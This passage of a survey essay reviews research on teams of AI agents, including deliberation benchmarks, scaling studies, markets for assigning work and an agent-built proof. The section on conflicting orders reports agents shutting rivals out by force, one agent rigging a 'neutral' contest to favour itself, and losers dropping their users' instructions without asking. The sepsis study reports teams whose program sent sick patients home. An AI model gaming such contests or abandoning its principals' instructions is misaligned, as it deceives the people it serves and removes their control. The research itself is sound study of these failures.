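| An extra agent summarises each round | GPT-4.1 | 4% | 24% |
| | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 17% | 71% |
| Exchange facts and doubts, then decide | GPT-4.1 | 4% | 80% |
| | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 17% | 73% |
| Consilience, with fixed rules | Average of 12 models | 26% | 83% |

In the third method, each agent spends two rounds sharing one or two relevant facts and giving a reason why the current favourite may be wrong. It then sums up the evidence and votes. Nobody tells the agents that their information differs. The gains from the first three methods may be smaller than they look, because the ordinary discussions in this comparison went unusually badly. On the full benchmark, Gemini 2.5 Flash had scored 55 per cent and GPT-4.1 about 34 per cent.

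Consilience takes over the job of a chairperson. As Babu, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Consilience*, describe it, each agent reports after every message how likely it thinks each option is. The controller then measures how uncertain and divided the group is, how much the last message added or repeated, how long the discussion has run, and whether the group has become confident without new evidence. It chooses one of four moves:

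- Challenge the leading answer.
- Ask a dissenter to explain.
- Ask for a new fact.
- Bring in somebody who has said little.

For the first two moves, the controller calls on the agent that disagrees most with the group, and for the other two, the agent that has spoken least. Before making a move, it can try all four on copies of the discussion and replace a poor choice. This check has a statistical guarantee that covers how well the proposed move scores on the controller's own measures, but not whether the group reaches the right answer. The check added almost no accuracy. Without it, the version with fixed rules averaged 82 per cent for the same 12 models. Removing the fourth move caused a larger drop than removing any other, so much of the benefit probably came from asking quiet agents what they knew.

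With Consilience, groups beat agents that had all the facts from the start, which averaged 70 per cent. However, those agents voted without discussion, and many were small models that struggled with the full set of facts. Qwen3-4B, for instance, scored 37 per cent with all the facts and 73 per cent in a controlled discussion. Working through evidence in stages therefore helps weak models, but a single agent might gain as much by doing this alone with the same facts. On a second benchmark of travel-planning tasks, the best version of the controller raised accuracy from 50 to 67 per cent.

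Full disclosure is impractical when there are too many facts to send. Chu and Shen tested this with one agent that knew an error code and another that held a manual. With messages limited to 64 tokens (word fragments), the pair answered all 100 questions correctly when the first agent sent the code and the second replied with the matching entry. They got 74 right when the second agent instead sent as many entries as would fit. Sending the code first had no advantage when a more compact format let all of a small manual fit. A manual with 1,024 entries needed a larger message limit even in the compact format, and the agent reading it still got 3 of 25 answers wrong until it had more room to reason.

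### Human groups and their members' ability

Li and colleagues gave three of the tasks to groups of four people, who chatted for up to 15 minutes. The share who chose correctly rose from 12.5 per cent before the discussion to 38.5 per cent afterwards, compared with 60.4 per cent of people who had all the facts. Discussion closed about half of the gap. For GPT-4.1 agents it closed about a third, raising the share from 1 to 23 per cent, compared with 73 per cent for agents that had all the facts. On what appear to be the same three tasks, Gemini 2.5 Flash groups reached 89 per cent, so by 2025 some AI groups were already better at this than people.

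People and agents also seem to fail at different points. Alsobay and colleagues had 281 groups of five people choose a host city for a sporting event, some with GPT-4o as a facilitator that called on quiet members. The groups with the facilitator brought up about three more of the 30 facts than the unaided groups, but only 23 per cent of them chose the best city, compared with 31 per cent of the unaided groups. That difference could easily be due to chance. If the groups with the facilitator had counted the pros and cons that came up, 63 per cent would have chosen correctly. People failed to use many of the facts they heard, whereas the agents on HiddenBench nearly always succeeded once the facts had been shared.

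In *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010) gave 192 groups a range of tasks, from visual puzzles to negotiations. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on others, and a single statistical factor accounted for 43 to 44 per cent of the differences in performance. This factor correlated only weakly with the members' average intelligence (0.15) and with that of the cleverest member (0.19). It was higher in groups whose members were good at reading emotions from photographs of eyes, and in groups where nobody dominated the conversation.

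Other researchers have had trouble reproducing the factor. *g versus c*, a review led by Luke Rowe, found that every attempt by Woolley and her co-authors succeeded, while every independent attempt partly or completely failed. *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (2021) supports the factor with data from 1,356 groups, but Rowe, Hattie and Munro object in *High-performing teams* (2024) that the paper left out published studies that had used other tests. Their own experiment, with only 29 groups, found two factors instead of one. They also cite work by Bates and Gupta in which members' individual intelligence explained about 80 per cent of the differences between groups.

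For AI agents, ability appears to matter more than Woolley and colleagues found for people. Babu and colleagues' results for 12 models imply a correlation of about 0.77 between a model's accuracy when given all the facts and its groups' accuracy after an ordinary discussion. This figure is not strictly comparable with Woolley and colleagues', because both AI scores come from the same tasks and the models, which range from a tiny one to DeepSeek-V4-Pro, vary in ability much more than human volunteers do. Every member of a group was also a copy of the same model, so a weak member never had a strong one to rely on.

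Ability is still a poor guide to which of two models will do better in a group. Phi-4 scored 88 per cent when given all the facts and Llama 3.1 8B only 61 per cent, but after ordinary discussions Phi-4's groups scored 20 per cent and Llama's 35 per cent. Equal speaking time went with better results in Woolley's groups, but it was not enough here, because the agents took turns in a fixed order and used them to repeat what everyone already knew.

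## Teams of agents in software and research

Most work involves more than making a decision, as a hiring committee does. It also has to be divided up, done and fitted together. People divide labour because they have different skills and limited time. Copies of one model have the same skills and do not need to sleep, and Anthropic notes that passing on the background to a task takes an agent about as much effort as acting on it. A team of agents therefore needs other advantages to be worth using, such as finishing sooner or catching more mistakes. Comparing the team with a single agent shows whether it has them.

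### One agent against four kinds of team

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, made this comparison on six sets of tasks with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The current version of the study covers 260 configurations, each a different combination of model, task set and way of organising the agents. Besides the single agent, there were four kinds of team, usually with three working agents:

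- Independent agents work alone, and a final step joins their answers without comparing them.
- A central coordinator hands out the work, checks it and combines the results.
- In a decentralised team, every agent discusses the task with every other.
- A hybrid team has a coordinator but also lets the agents talk to one another directly.

The table shows average success rates for three of the five arrangements.

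| Task | One agent | Independent agents | Central coordinator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 55% | 63.1% |
| Web research | 31.8% | 21% | 31.9% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 56% | 62.1% |
| Crafting items in Minecraft | 56.8% | 17.0% | 28.2% |
| Fixing software bugs | 52.2% | 44.4% | 50.6% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 35.0% | 27.8% |

Using a team lowered the success rate by an average of 0.3 per cent across all the tasks and all four kinds of team. Results for particular tasks ranged from a gain of 81 per cent to a loss of 70 per cent. Decentralised teams did best on web research and office tasks, but beat the single agent by only about three percentage points on each.

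Financial analysis is easy to divide among agents. One agent can read a company's regulatory filings while another follows the news and a third looks at its operations, and the coordinator then combines their findings. A single agent went through the same kinds of sources one at a time and covered less ground. In Minecraft, each step depends on the one before. A single agent looked up a recipe, placed the materials and crafted the item. A coordinated team assigned one agent to look up the recipe and another to check the inventory, which every agent could already see, and only the third agent did anything necessary.

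Kim and colleagues describe the budgets as equal, but they allowed a single agent at most 10 steps and the three workers under a coordinator up to 45 between them. On average, coordinated teams succeeded about as often as single agents but had less than a third as many successes per token, so they must have used about three times as many tokens. Some of the gain in financial analysis may therefore come from doing more work. The unequal limits are a less likely explanation for the losses in Minecraft, because the teams did worse there despite their larger allowance.

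The study is best known for the idea that teams stop helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45 per cent of the time. This figure comes from a formula fitted to all 260 results, in which the effect of adding agents is proportional to

0.040 − 0.236b

Here b is the single agent's success rate, measured in standard deviations above the average. The effect is zero when b is 0.17, a success rate of about 45 per cent. Kim and colleagues call this their most robust finding, but it rests on only six task sets. Once they allowed for the similarity of results within a set, the 0.236 was no longer statistically significant. The tendency of all arrangements to do better on tasks where single agents do better remained significant, but that is a different and much less surprising claim. Command-line tasks also fit the threshold poorly, because single agents succeeded only 34 per cent of the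 time and adding a coordinator still made results worse. Whether a task splits into separate parts looks like a better guide than the single agent's success rate.

At web research with three newer models, the best team beat the single agent by 3 percentage points for GPT-5.2 and by 14 for both Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. But picking the best of four teams after seeing the results favours the teams. When Kim and colleagues mixed a strong and a weak model from the same company, strong workers under a weak coordinator did 2 to 5 points better than weak workers under a strong one. The differences are small, but strong workers with a weak coordinator did better for all three companies.

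### New ways to go wrong

Cemri and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, sorted the failures of agent teams into design faults, agents working at cross purposes, and poor checking of the result. Kim and colleagues built on this classification to examine their own runs. Single agents lost track of something they had already established at a rate of 16 to 25 per cent, and a coordinator reduced this to 8 per cent. But teams also misread messages and assigned clashing tasks, which a single agent cannot do. These failures occurred at a rate of 2 per cent with a coordinator and 12 per cent in hybrid teams, where agents had to keep track of two lines of communication.

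Kim and colleagues estimate that errors multiplied 17-fold among independent agents and about fourfold under a coordinator. These figures are estimates of extra work, based on the agents' transcripts. The teams failed only 1.1 to 1.3 times as many tasks as a single agent.

### Forty-five agents looking for security flaws

Searching for security flaws should suit a team of agents, because an agent that misses a flaw does not spoil the others' work. Anthropic gave 45 agents the same instructions to find flaws in 15 open-source software projects. Each agent had its own virtual computer and could coordinate with the others on a shared forum. The agents reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent decided which were valid and new. For comparison, other agents searched independently, each in a part of the code that Anthropic assigned it.

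Running on Claude Mythos Preview, the coordinating agents found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, and the independent agents found 21 using 6.5 million. The coordinating agents used about 102,000 tokens per flaw and the independent agents used about 310,000, which looks like a threefold advantage for coordinating agents.

But the independent agents were told to stay in each project's core directories, while the coordinating agents found roughly half of their flaws elsewhere. Counting only the 133 or so flaws they found in the core code, the coordinating agents used about 203,000 tokens per flaw. Anthropic regards this as comparable to the independent agents' figure, but it is about a third lower, even though it includes all the tokens the coordinating agents spent searching outside the core. They may therefore have kept some advantage in the core code, but most of their apparent advantage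 came from searching where flaws were easier to find.

Independent agents might have done the same if they had been free to search anywhere. Or they might have crowded into the same few files, as identical agents crowded onto one road in the experiments by Ezaki and colleagues. A shared forum could prevent that. Testing this would require a third group of agents that could search anywhere but had no forum.

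The coordinating agents found more than half of the flaws that the independent agents did (12 of 21), although Anthropic considers this overlap small enough to call the two methods largely complementary. The coordinating agents also built their own tools and came to specialise in particular kinds of flaw, which their identical instructions did not require. The choice of model also made a large difference, as a coordinating group running on Opus 4.8 found only 41 flaws.

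### Eighty agents building one game

Writing a large program is harder to share out than searching one, since a change to one part can break another. A simple example shows how a team can become too large. Suppose that one agent would need 100 hours to write a program, that 90 of those hours can be shared out equally, and that every agent spends one hour keeping up with each of its colleagues. A team of n agents then finishes in

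10 + 90/n + (n − 1) hours

Ten agents take 28 hours. Eighty take about 90 hours, only slightly less than one agent working alone, because each spends 79 hours coordinating with the others and just over one hour on its share of the program.

The best team size depends on the invented figures, but real teams show a similar pattern. In tests of agents building web applications, *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) finds that token use per agent was lowest in teams of about eight and rose in larger teams. Total token use kept rising as agents joined, so a team of eight still used more tokens than a single agent.

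Anthropic gave much larger teams 12 hours to build a browser-based fantasy game. As teams grew from 10 agents to 80, they merged a smaller share of their proposed changes into the shared program, and the share fell steeply for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. With 80 agents, the Sonnet 4.6 team proposed 876 changes and the Opus 4.6 team 980, but they merged few of them. The changes often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them.

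Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents merged most of their changes, but they did so by hardly working together. The typical agent kept to files it had written almost entirely itself. In the example, this cuts the hour each agent spends on each colleague. Human programmers often give every module an owner for the same reason, so this is not necessarily a fault, as long as somebody checks that the modules work together. Only Sonnet 5 agents kept a high merge rate while also working on one another's files.

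Some teams received only a general instruction to form groups and cooperate. Others were told which groups to form, such as programmers, artists and play testers, or were given a chief executive agent and told to take assignments from it. The choice of instructions made little difference, and all the games were bad. They ran at speeds that didn't suit people and had baffling controls.

Anthropic blames the models' poor taste in games. That would explain why reorganising the team did not help, because none of the agents knew what makes a game enjoyable and new job titles could not teach them. A human chief executive may know the customers better than the programmers do, but an AI chief executive that is a copy of its staff has the same taste and no extra information. The experiment had no single-agent baseline, so a lone agent might have produced an equally good or bad game at much lower cost.

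### When the orders conflict

Anthropic examined what happens when agents receive contradictory orders, which a good manager would avoid giving. It told three copies of a model to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language. None knew about the others at first. This is conflict as Hammond and colleagues define it, because at most one of the three could do what it was told.

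Anthropic ran 120 four-hour episodes per model and classified the outcomes into four types: force, in which one agent shut out the others; passivity, in which all but one gave up; a truce that every agent accepted; and no settlement. With Mythos 5, 98 per cent of episodes ended in a truce, whereas most of those with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were never settled. Greater ability alone did not make agents more peaceful. In some episodes with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, one agent won by force, but the agents later reversed the result and agreed on a truce.

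Agents can reach a truce without giving their principals what they wanted. Some agents stopped and asked a human to decide, which most managers would probably prefer. In several Mythos 5 episodes, however, the agents held a contest to see which language performed best. In one, the eventual winner had looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour its own language. The losers conceded and dropped their users' instructions without asking.

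### A proof in number theory

On 2 December 2026, Google DeepMind published one of the clearest successes for a team of agents. Whole numbers split into primes in only one way, but in larger number systems called quadratic fields this can fail, and the class group measures how badly. In 1984 Henri Cohen and Hendrik Lenstra predicted how class groups behave on average. Radar Digital's *DeepMind claims proof of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026) explains that the agents proved one of these predictions, that for imaginary quadratic fields the 5-torsion subgroup, a part of the class group, has an average size of exactly 2. Mathematicians had proved the matching result for 3 in 1971 but had been unable to show even that the average for 5 was finite. DeepMind reports that the main theorems passed a check in Lean 4, a program that verifies every logical step, but it had not released the code for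 that check when it published the papers.

The team, called Cogentic, ran on an unreleased version of Gemini 4. According to a Chinese account, 新智元's *谷歌隐藏版Gemini 4 攻破菲奖级数论难题！261页论文通过Lean验证* (2026), a coordinator sets out several approaches to the problem, and separate agents pursue them in parallel. Some reviewers then search each draft for errors, while others compare the drafts to find mistakes that all of them share. Both groups treat every step as wrong until it is proved. If a draft fails, the team saves any intermediate results that hold up and a record of the approaches that failed.

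This design addresses two weaknesses of agent groups. Comparing drafts side by side guards against correlated errors, and the saved results let later agents use what earlier ones discovered. The coordinator is not allowed to hold mathematical opinions, guess the answer or favour one approach, so it cannot steer every agent towards the same mistake. It does not need mathematical judgement, because others can check each step of a proof. Nobody can check in the same way whether a game is fun, which may be why a chief executive added so little there.

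One mathematician, Carlo Pagano of DeepMind and Concordia University, worked with the agents. Faisal (2026), in *DeepMind Says Gemini 4 Agents Proved a 42-Year-Old Maths Conjecture*, describes Pagano as steering the system, but 新智元 reports that the agents found the proof themselves. They first greatly improved the known upper limit on the average, then proved that the average was finite, and the researchers pushed them on towards the exact value. Pagano worked out the main idea afterwards by studying what they had written. His largest contribution was to extend that idea into a method for every odd prime. He gave the method back to the agents, who used it to find a new proof of the 1971 theorem and the results in a second paper.

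None of the three reports mentions an agent working alone on the same problem with the same computing budget. The proof shows that a team organised in this way can do first-rate research, but it is unknown how much the division of labour contributed.

### A harm outside everyone's job

Software modules that each pass their own tests can still do harm when run together. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Aligning AI Teams*, using teams of one project manager and eight coders, all using the same Claude model. The manager divided a program into eight modules and gave one to each coder. The coders shared a folder but could not message one another. For comparison, a single coder built the whole program.

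In the main task, the program had to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The agents' goals were to catch at least 95 per cent of sepsis cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less. They built the program with the records of 400 patients, and the researchers tested it on another 100, of whom 28 had sepsis.

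If the program treats t of the 100 patients, the average cost in dollars is

[4,000t + 500(100 − t)] / 100 = 500 + 35t

The agents could not both catch 95 per cent of the 28 sepsis cases and keep the average cost to $1,000, so they had to decide which goal mattered more. Catching 95 per cent means treating at least 27 patients, which costs an average of $1,445 even if every diagnosis is correct. Keeping the average to $1,000 means treating at most 14, so even a perfect program would send home half of the patients with sepsis.

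Srinivasan and colleagues used the single agent's decision as the standard and measured safety as the percentage of sepsis cases caught. The table shows how many points higher the single agent and four modified teams scored than the ordinary team.

| Model | Single agent | Team with group chat | Team with safety lead | Team with safety document | Team with lead and document |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
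| Mythos Preview | 59.5 | 54.2 | 78.9 | 53.5 | 84.2 |
| Opus 4.7 | 35.7 | 15.9 | 23.1 | 15.8 | 29.0 |
| Opus 4.6 | 34.8 | −2.8 | 37.6 | 7.3 | 36.1 |
| Opus 4.1 | 4.7 | 6.3 | −0.6 | 10.5 | 10.9 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 15.9 | 5.3 | 19.1 |

The gap for Mythos Preview means the ordinary team's program missed 16 or 17 more of the 28 cases than the single agent's did. The team did better on the budget because it treated fewer people. But it had nine agents, so a shortage of agents cannot explain why it caught fewer cases.

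More capable models had larger gaps on the first task, but not on a second, in which the agents built a program to recommend news articles and had to weigh readership against misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on the second task, at 3 points, while the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17. A good result from a single agent, or from a team on one task, is therefore a poor guide to how a team will behave on another task.

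### Who was supposed to notice

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem to somebody else. Psychologists have studied it since the 1960s in bystanders who fail to help in an emergency. In a team of agents, it might mean that nobody runs the whole program on real patients' records, because each coder has been given only one module. A coder who does see that the program is sending sick people home may also decide that fixing it is another agent's job.

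The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the transcripts and record whether any agent in a run had tested the complete program, noticed harm to patients, and tried to fix it. With Mythos Preview, teams did all three less often than single agents. Across the five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than ordinary teams. In a regression, the difference fell to 18 points after controlling for testing, 17 after adding noticing harm, and 4 after adding attempts to fix it, so the three behaviours together account for 84 per cent of the gap.

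That does not prove that the behaviours caused the gap, because the researchers observed them rather than assigning them at random. Sonnet 4.6 also had information on each program's performance before it read the transcripts, which could have biased its judgement, although it had to support every finding with a quotation. On the news task, the same three behaviours accounted for only 16 per cent of the gap, which was not statistically significant. Diffusion of responsibility is a convincing explanation of the sepsis results, but it does not explain most of the news results.

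The coders were, in one sense, following instructions, and agents that rewrite other people's modules whenever they disapprove can be dangerous too. In Coase's account of the firm, an employer could fill gaps in a worker's duties by giving further directions, but the project manager in these teams assigned eight tasks at the start, none of which was to check the whole project.

### Why a safety lead worked better than review

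The safety lead was one of the eight coders, was responsible for the complete program and was allowed to change any file. About 76 per cent of the improvement was associated with more testing, noticing and fixing, which is consistent with the lead doing the job that the others had left undone.

Reviews by dedicated reviewers, the other coders and the manager all failed to close the gap. Reviewers ordinarily checked one module at a time, and a module can meet its specification and still contribute to a harmful program. Telling reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system did not work reliably either, probably because they could only approve a submission or ask its author for changes, while the fix might belong in someone else's module.

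Telling all eight coders to take personal responsibility for safety did not close the gap, so shared responsibility was apparently not enough. Telling them to report concerns to the manager did not close it either. The manager could read the files but not edit them, so it relied on others to carry out its decisions. The safety lead, by contrast, had both the duty to review the whole program and the power to repair it.

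Group chat closed most of the gap for Mythos Preview and nearly half of it for Opus 4.7, but it did not help Opus 4.6. A chat lets a coder raise a problem without making anyone responsible for solving it, and the stronger models may have been better at agreeing on who should.

The safety document worked differently. Before dividing up the job, the manager wrote down what the whole system had to do to be safe and gave this to every coder. Teams with the document did not test the program or notice harm more often than teams without it, and testing and noticing harm explain only 6 per cent of its benefit. Srinivasan and colleagues infer that it made each coder more cautious when writing their own module. The lead and the document therefore complement each other, which fits the finding that combining them was most reliable. On the news task, where the lead alone added less than 2 points on average,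 the lead and the document together brought every model except Opus 4.6 to within a few points of the single agent.

On the sepsis task, Mythos Preview scored about 25 points higher with the combination than the single agent did. Some of that gain comes from a different choice between the two goals, and each additional patient treated costs $3,500 more than a discharge. A hospital might well want to make that choice itself rather than leave it to how its agents are organised.

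The size of these gaps may not be typical, because Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models and chose tasks on which an earlier study had found teams to be less safe. In a third set of tasks, teams wrote consulting proposals, some for ethically dubious clients. Opus 4.1 teams wrote clearly less ethical proposals than a single agent, but most of the other models showed smaller gaps. Adding an ethics lead with authority over the team, outside the normal chain of command, raised the Opus 4.1 teams' scores above the single agent's.

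## Assigning work by manager or by auction

Coase's question about firms also arises inside an AI system. When several agents could take the next step of a job, a central coordinator can choose one of them, or the agents can bid for the work. A coordinator has to know what every agent is good at, while a bidding agent only has to know its own abilities. But bidding takes computing time. *Alignment as Institutional Design* (2026) argues that if every neuron in a network bid against every other, the bidding would use far more computation than the useful work.

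Computer scientists designed such auctions long before language models existed. In Reid Smith's contract net (1980), a computer with a task to hand out announces it, other computers reply with bids describing how well they could do it, and the first computer picks a winner. The winner may split the task and announce the parts in the same way. In 1988, Mark Miller and Eric Drexler proposed a design in which programs would charge one another for processor time, storage and services. Eric Baum's Hayek system (1999) learned by using money to select among simple programs. The programs bid for the right to make the next move, and those that helped gained money while the others ran out and were removed.

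### How Economy of Minds pays its agents

Qi, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Economy of Minds*, adapted Baum's system to language models at Harvard. An earlier proposal, *Mindstorms in Natural Language-Based Societies of Mind* (2023), had already used the same name for a society of models that pay each other and can go bankrupt. In the Harvard version, all the agents in a group run on the same model and differ only in their prompts. One prompt tells an agent when to wake up, and another tells it what to do. A job proceeds as follows:

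1. Each agent looks at the work so far and decides whether to wake up.
2. Among the agents that are awake, the one with the highest bid takes the next step.
3. That agent pays its bid to the agent that acted just before it. The first agent to act pays the system instead.
4. When the job ends, the last agent to act receives a reward that depends on the result.

Computer scientists call this payment scheme a bucket brigade, after the line of people who pass buckets of water towards a fire. Only the last agent receives the reward, but each earlier agent in effect sells its work to the next one. Suppose a planner bids $2, an executor $5 and a verifier $8 to work on a maths problem with a reward of $10.

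| Agent | Pays | Receives if the answer is right | Profit if right | Profit if wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Planner | $2 to the system | $5 from the executor | $3 | $3 |
| Executor | $5 to the planner | $8 from the verifier | $3 | $3 |
| Verifier | $8 to the executor | $10 reward | $2 | −$8 |

The planner and the executor earn $3 even when the answer is wrong, but not indefinitely. The verifier breaks even only if 80 per cent of the answers are right. If a careless executor lowers this to 60 per cent, the verifier loses an average of $2 per problem and eventually goes bankrupt. If the best remaining verifier bids only $4, the executor pays $5, receives $4 and starts losing money too. The executor loses money sooner if verifiers can recognise bad work and decline to bid, because it then gets nothing for the $5 it paid.

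Agents also pay rent from time to time, so one that never acts runs out of money. Bankrupt agents leave the group. Their replacements are either variations on the richest agent or corrected versions of agents that failed.

Each agent is assigned a bid, which then stays fixed. A newcomer's bid is set slightly above its highest rival's at the first auction for which it wakes up, so it wins at least once. Agents that bid more than their turn is worth go bankrupt, while low bidders grow rich and their variants enter with slightly higher bids. Qi and colleagues prove that, if payoffs are stable and good newcomers keep arriving, the highest surviving bid ends up no more than one newcomer's increment below the value of acting. They also tried letting the models name their own bids, but fixed bids worked best. This fits Baum's finding that adjustable bids can set off speculative bubbles.

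Hurwicz's problem of honest reporting does not arise in the bidding, because the agents cannot choose their bids. But they are hardly traders, since they do not act to increase their own profit, as Gemp, Trivedi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions*. The money serves as a score that the system uses to decide which prompts to keep.

### What the economy achieved

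Qi and colleagues tested the system on five tasks and limited what each agent could do. In financial research, for example, each agent could use only one of four tools. The table compares the system with single agents without these limits.

| Task | Economy of Minds | Single agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Maths problems, with Llama 3.1 8B | 43.9% on average, 57.0% in the best run | 51.9% |
| Financial research | 52.5% on average, 65.0% in the best run | 45.0% |
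| Chip design (energy use × delay, lower is better) | 39.3 | 43.1 |

Qi and colleagues report in their introduction that accuracy on the maths problems rose from 15.9 to 57.0 per cent. But the 57.0 per cent comes from the best run, and the average run did worse than the single agent.

On the other two tasks, Qi and colleagues compared the system with methods that also improve by trial and error. In scientific research, it averaged 8.5 per cent, compared with 1.8 per cent for GEA, a group of self-improving agents. In a task of moving data cheaply between computing centres, its average cost was 673, compared with 930 for OpenEvolve, which repeatedly rewrites a program and keeps the best versions. These comparisons are fairer than those with the single agents in the table, which had no chance to improve their prompts on practice problems. GEA also scored 50 per cent in financial research, which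 leaves the system a much smaller lead there.

In financial research, removing the auction lowered the system's average from 52.5 to 48.0 per cent. The average fell to 33.5 per cent without the variations on rich agents and to 26.0 per cent without the replacements based on failed ones. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from improving and discarding prompts, though the system needs the payments to determine which prompts to keep.

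Qi and colleagues also added an agent that could use all four tools, to see whether it would take over. Its variants multiplied briefly and then died out, leaving one generalist, while some groups of specialists grew to between five and eight agents. A firm might do better than this market by spending the same money on one strong model. In *Building an Economy of AI Minds*, Qi told John (2026) that the team plans to compare the market with a single strong model, giving each the same computing budget.

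### Agents that learn what to bid

Gemp and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, kept the chain of payments but gave each agent a small network that learned to bid for profit. In one test, agents with access to different collections of documents competed to gather evidence for an answer. The market answered 73.4 per cent of questions correctly, compared with 48.4 per cent for a single agent on the same model and 78.8 per cent for a single agent on a stronger one. It cost about a tenth as much as the stronger model. But when the agents learned to bid by a different method, the market's success rate was only 40.0 per cent.

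A market can also be expensive to run. Before each auction, a separate model scored how relevant each agent was to the work so far, which is much of what a manager would do. This scoring accounted for almost half of the market's cost, and for 94 per cent in a second test that required combining facts from several paragraphs. In that test, the market was about as accurate as a single agent on the same model (85.0 against 84.8 per cent) but cost about eight times as much.

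Gemp and colleagues tested an auction on maths problems, in which agents bid to check or improve an answer until submitting it was worth more than further work. The auction scored 74.8 per cent, while a manager model that decided when to continue scored 72.6 per cent at a similar cost. The difference is statistically significant, but they trained the bidders' estimates of value and only prompted the manager.

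Such markets need competition at every step. If the verifier in the earlier example had no competitors and could choose its bid, it would offer a penny instead of $8. The executor, having paid $5, would go bankrupt, and the planner would then have no buyer. Gemp and colleagues saw this collapse in simulated chains of translators with one agent per step. With four competitors per step, all their bidding methods kept the chain going. The competitors must also differ a little, because exact copies bid away all the profit and leave their owners no reason to take part. A company that owns every agent can avoid both problems by assigning the work directly.

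### A manager that cost four times as much

In *Why Coase needs Hayek* (Strange Loop Canon, 2026), Rohit Krishnan compared a manager with a market on 15 tasks he wrote, five each in coding, reasoning and synthesising information. In the first arrangement, one strong model worked alone. In the second, a managing model split up each task, sent the parts to three workers, criticised the combined answer and revised it. In the third, three models bid for each task, and the system chose a winner, judged its answer and updated its reputation. If the answer was poor, another model could try.

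| Arrangement | Average score out of 10 | Total cost | Score on reasoning tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One model alone | 7.2 | $1.69 | 5.1 |
| Manager and three workers | 6.7 | $5.33 | 5.2 |
| Market of three models | 7.2 | $1.34 | 7.1 |

The market's lead over the manager came from the reasoning tasks. Assuming all 15 tasks counted equally, the market averaged about 7.25 on the other ten, compared with 7.45 for the manager and 8.25 for the lone model. One probability problem accounted for much of the lead, since only the market ever found the right answer, 10/33. A problem on which the market scored 10 and the manager 0 would add 0.67 to the difference between their overall averages, more than the market's lead of 0.5. The experiment is therefore too small to show that markets produce better answers.

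The difference in cost is larger, but it reflects the way this manager worked. It divided, criticised and revised every task, whether or not the task needed it. A manager that gave each task to one suitable worker would have cost far less. This manager did best on a coding task that split naturally into parts, much as the coordinators tested by Kim and colleagues did best on work that was easy to divide.

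### Bids, retries and different models

Krishnan thinks the market won because a different model could try again after a failure, not because of the bidding, which was poor. Of 15 coding runs, nine went to GPT-5.2 and no model took four.

A made-up example shows how much retries can help. A task is worth $10. A cheap model costs $1 per attempt and solves half of all tasks, while an expensive one costs $4 and solves 80 per cent, and whether one model solves a task doesn't affect the other's chance of solving it. Always using the cheap model gains an average of $4 per task (half of $10, minus $1). Always using the expensive one also gains $4, and so does running both at once.

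If each model knew in advance which tasks it could solve, an auction could give each task to the cheapest capable model and skip tasks that none could solve, for an average gain of $6.90. A manager who knows nothing about individual tasks can still gain $6 by trying the cheap model first and using the expensive one only if it fails, provided that checking answers is cheap and reliable.

Fradkin and Krishnan (2026), in *MarketBench*, tested whether bidding adds anything beyond this. Six models bid to fix 50 real software bugs, and if the first model failed, a different one made a second attempt. This market fixed 29 bugs, while GPT-5.2 alone fixed 24. GPT-5.2 also had two attempts at each bug, so the difference suggests that using different models helped, although it could easily be chance (p = 0.3).

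They then replaced the auction with a manager, a single model that read the tasks and assigned them to the same six workers. The manager's workers fixed 27 bugs, and a new run of the market fixed 23. The two market runs differed by six bugs, so a gap of four does not show that the manager was better. But there is no sign that the bidding itself helped.

The likely reason is that the models were poor at predicting their own success. On a larger set of 93 bugs, all six models solved between 75 and 81 per cent, but their average predictions ranged from 61 to 93 per cent. Gemini 3 Pro was the most overconfident, and it worsened the market's second run by outbidding better workers. Too little confidence can be just as harmful. In a simulated auction where each model bid alone against a random maximum price, GPT-5.2's predictions were so low that it won only 5 per cent of the time and earned less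 than 2 per cent of the profit it could have made.

In *Agent, Know Thyself! (and bid accordingly)*, Fradkin and Krishnan showed the models their past results. The models' average prediction of their own success rate rose from 73 to 81 per cent, close to the true rate of 79, but profits in the simulated auctions hardly changed. Fradkin and Krishnan explain that a bidder can be right on average and still not know which tasks suit it. An auction depends on bidders knowing which tasks suit them. These models are about a year old, and developers could train models to assess themselves better.

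Even if agents bid accurately, handing work from one to another would take effort. A reader of Krishnan and Fradkin's essay points out that a new agent has to read the history of a long project before continuing it, so the agent already doing the work has an advantage. Another reader suggests grouping agents into small firms, which would assign work by order internally and bid against each other for larger jobs. This is close to Coase's own answer, and the size of each firm would depend on whether another handover takes more effort than another order.

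### Whether real firms will shrink or grow

A company that owns ten thousand agents could assign their work by auction and still be one very large firm. The size of firms depends instead on whether they buy services from other companies or produce them in-house.

Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity?*, argue that AI agents could sharply reduce the transaction costs that Coase used to explain why firms exist. They expect large shifts in what firms make themselves and what they buy, but don't say that firms will necessarily shrink. Krishnan describes a scenario in which firms do shrink. A manufacturer that employs an engineer because repairs are hard to specify in advance could instead have an agent hire one within minutes of each breakdown.

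But the costs of management may fall too. Suppose buying a service costs a company $100 in searching, haggling and checking, while managing its own staff to do the same job costs $80. The company keeps the work in-house, and still does so if AI halves both costs, to $50 and $40. It starts buying only if the cost of management falls much less, say to $60.

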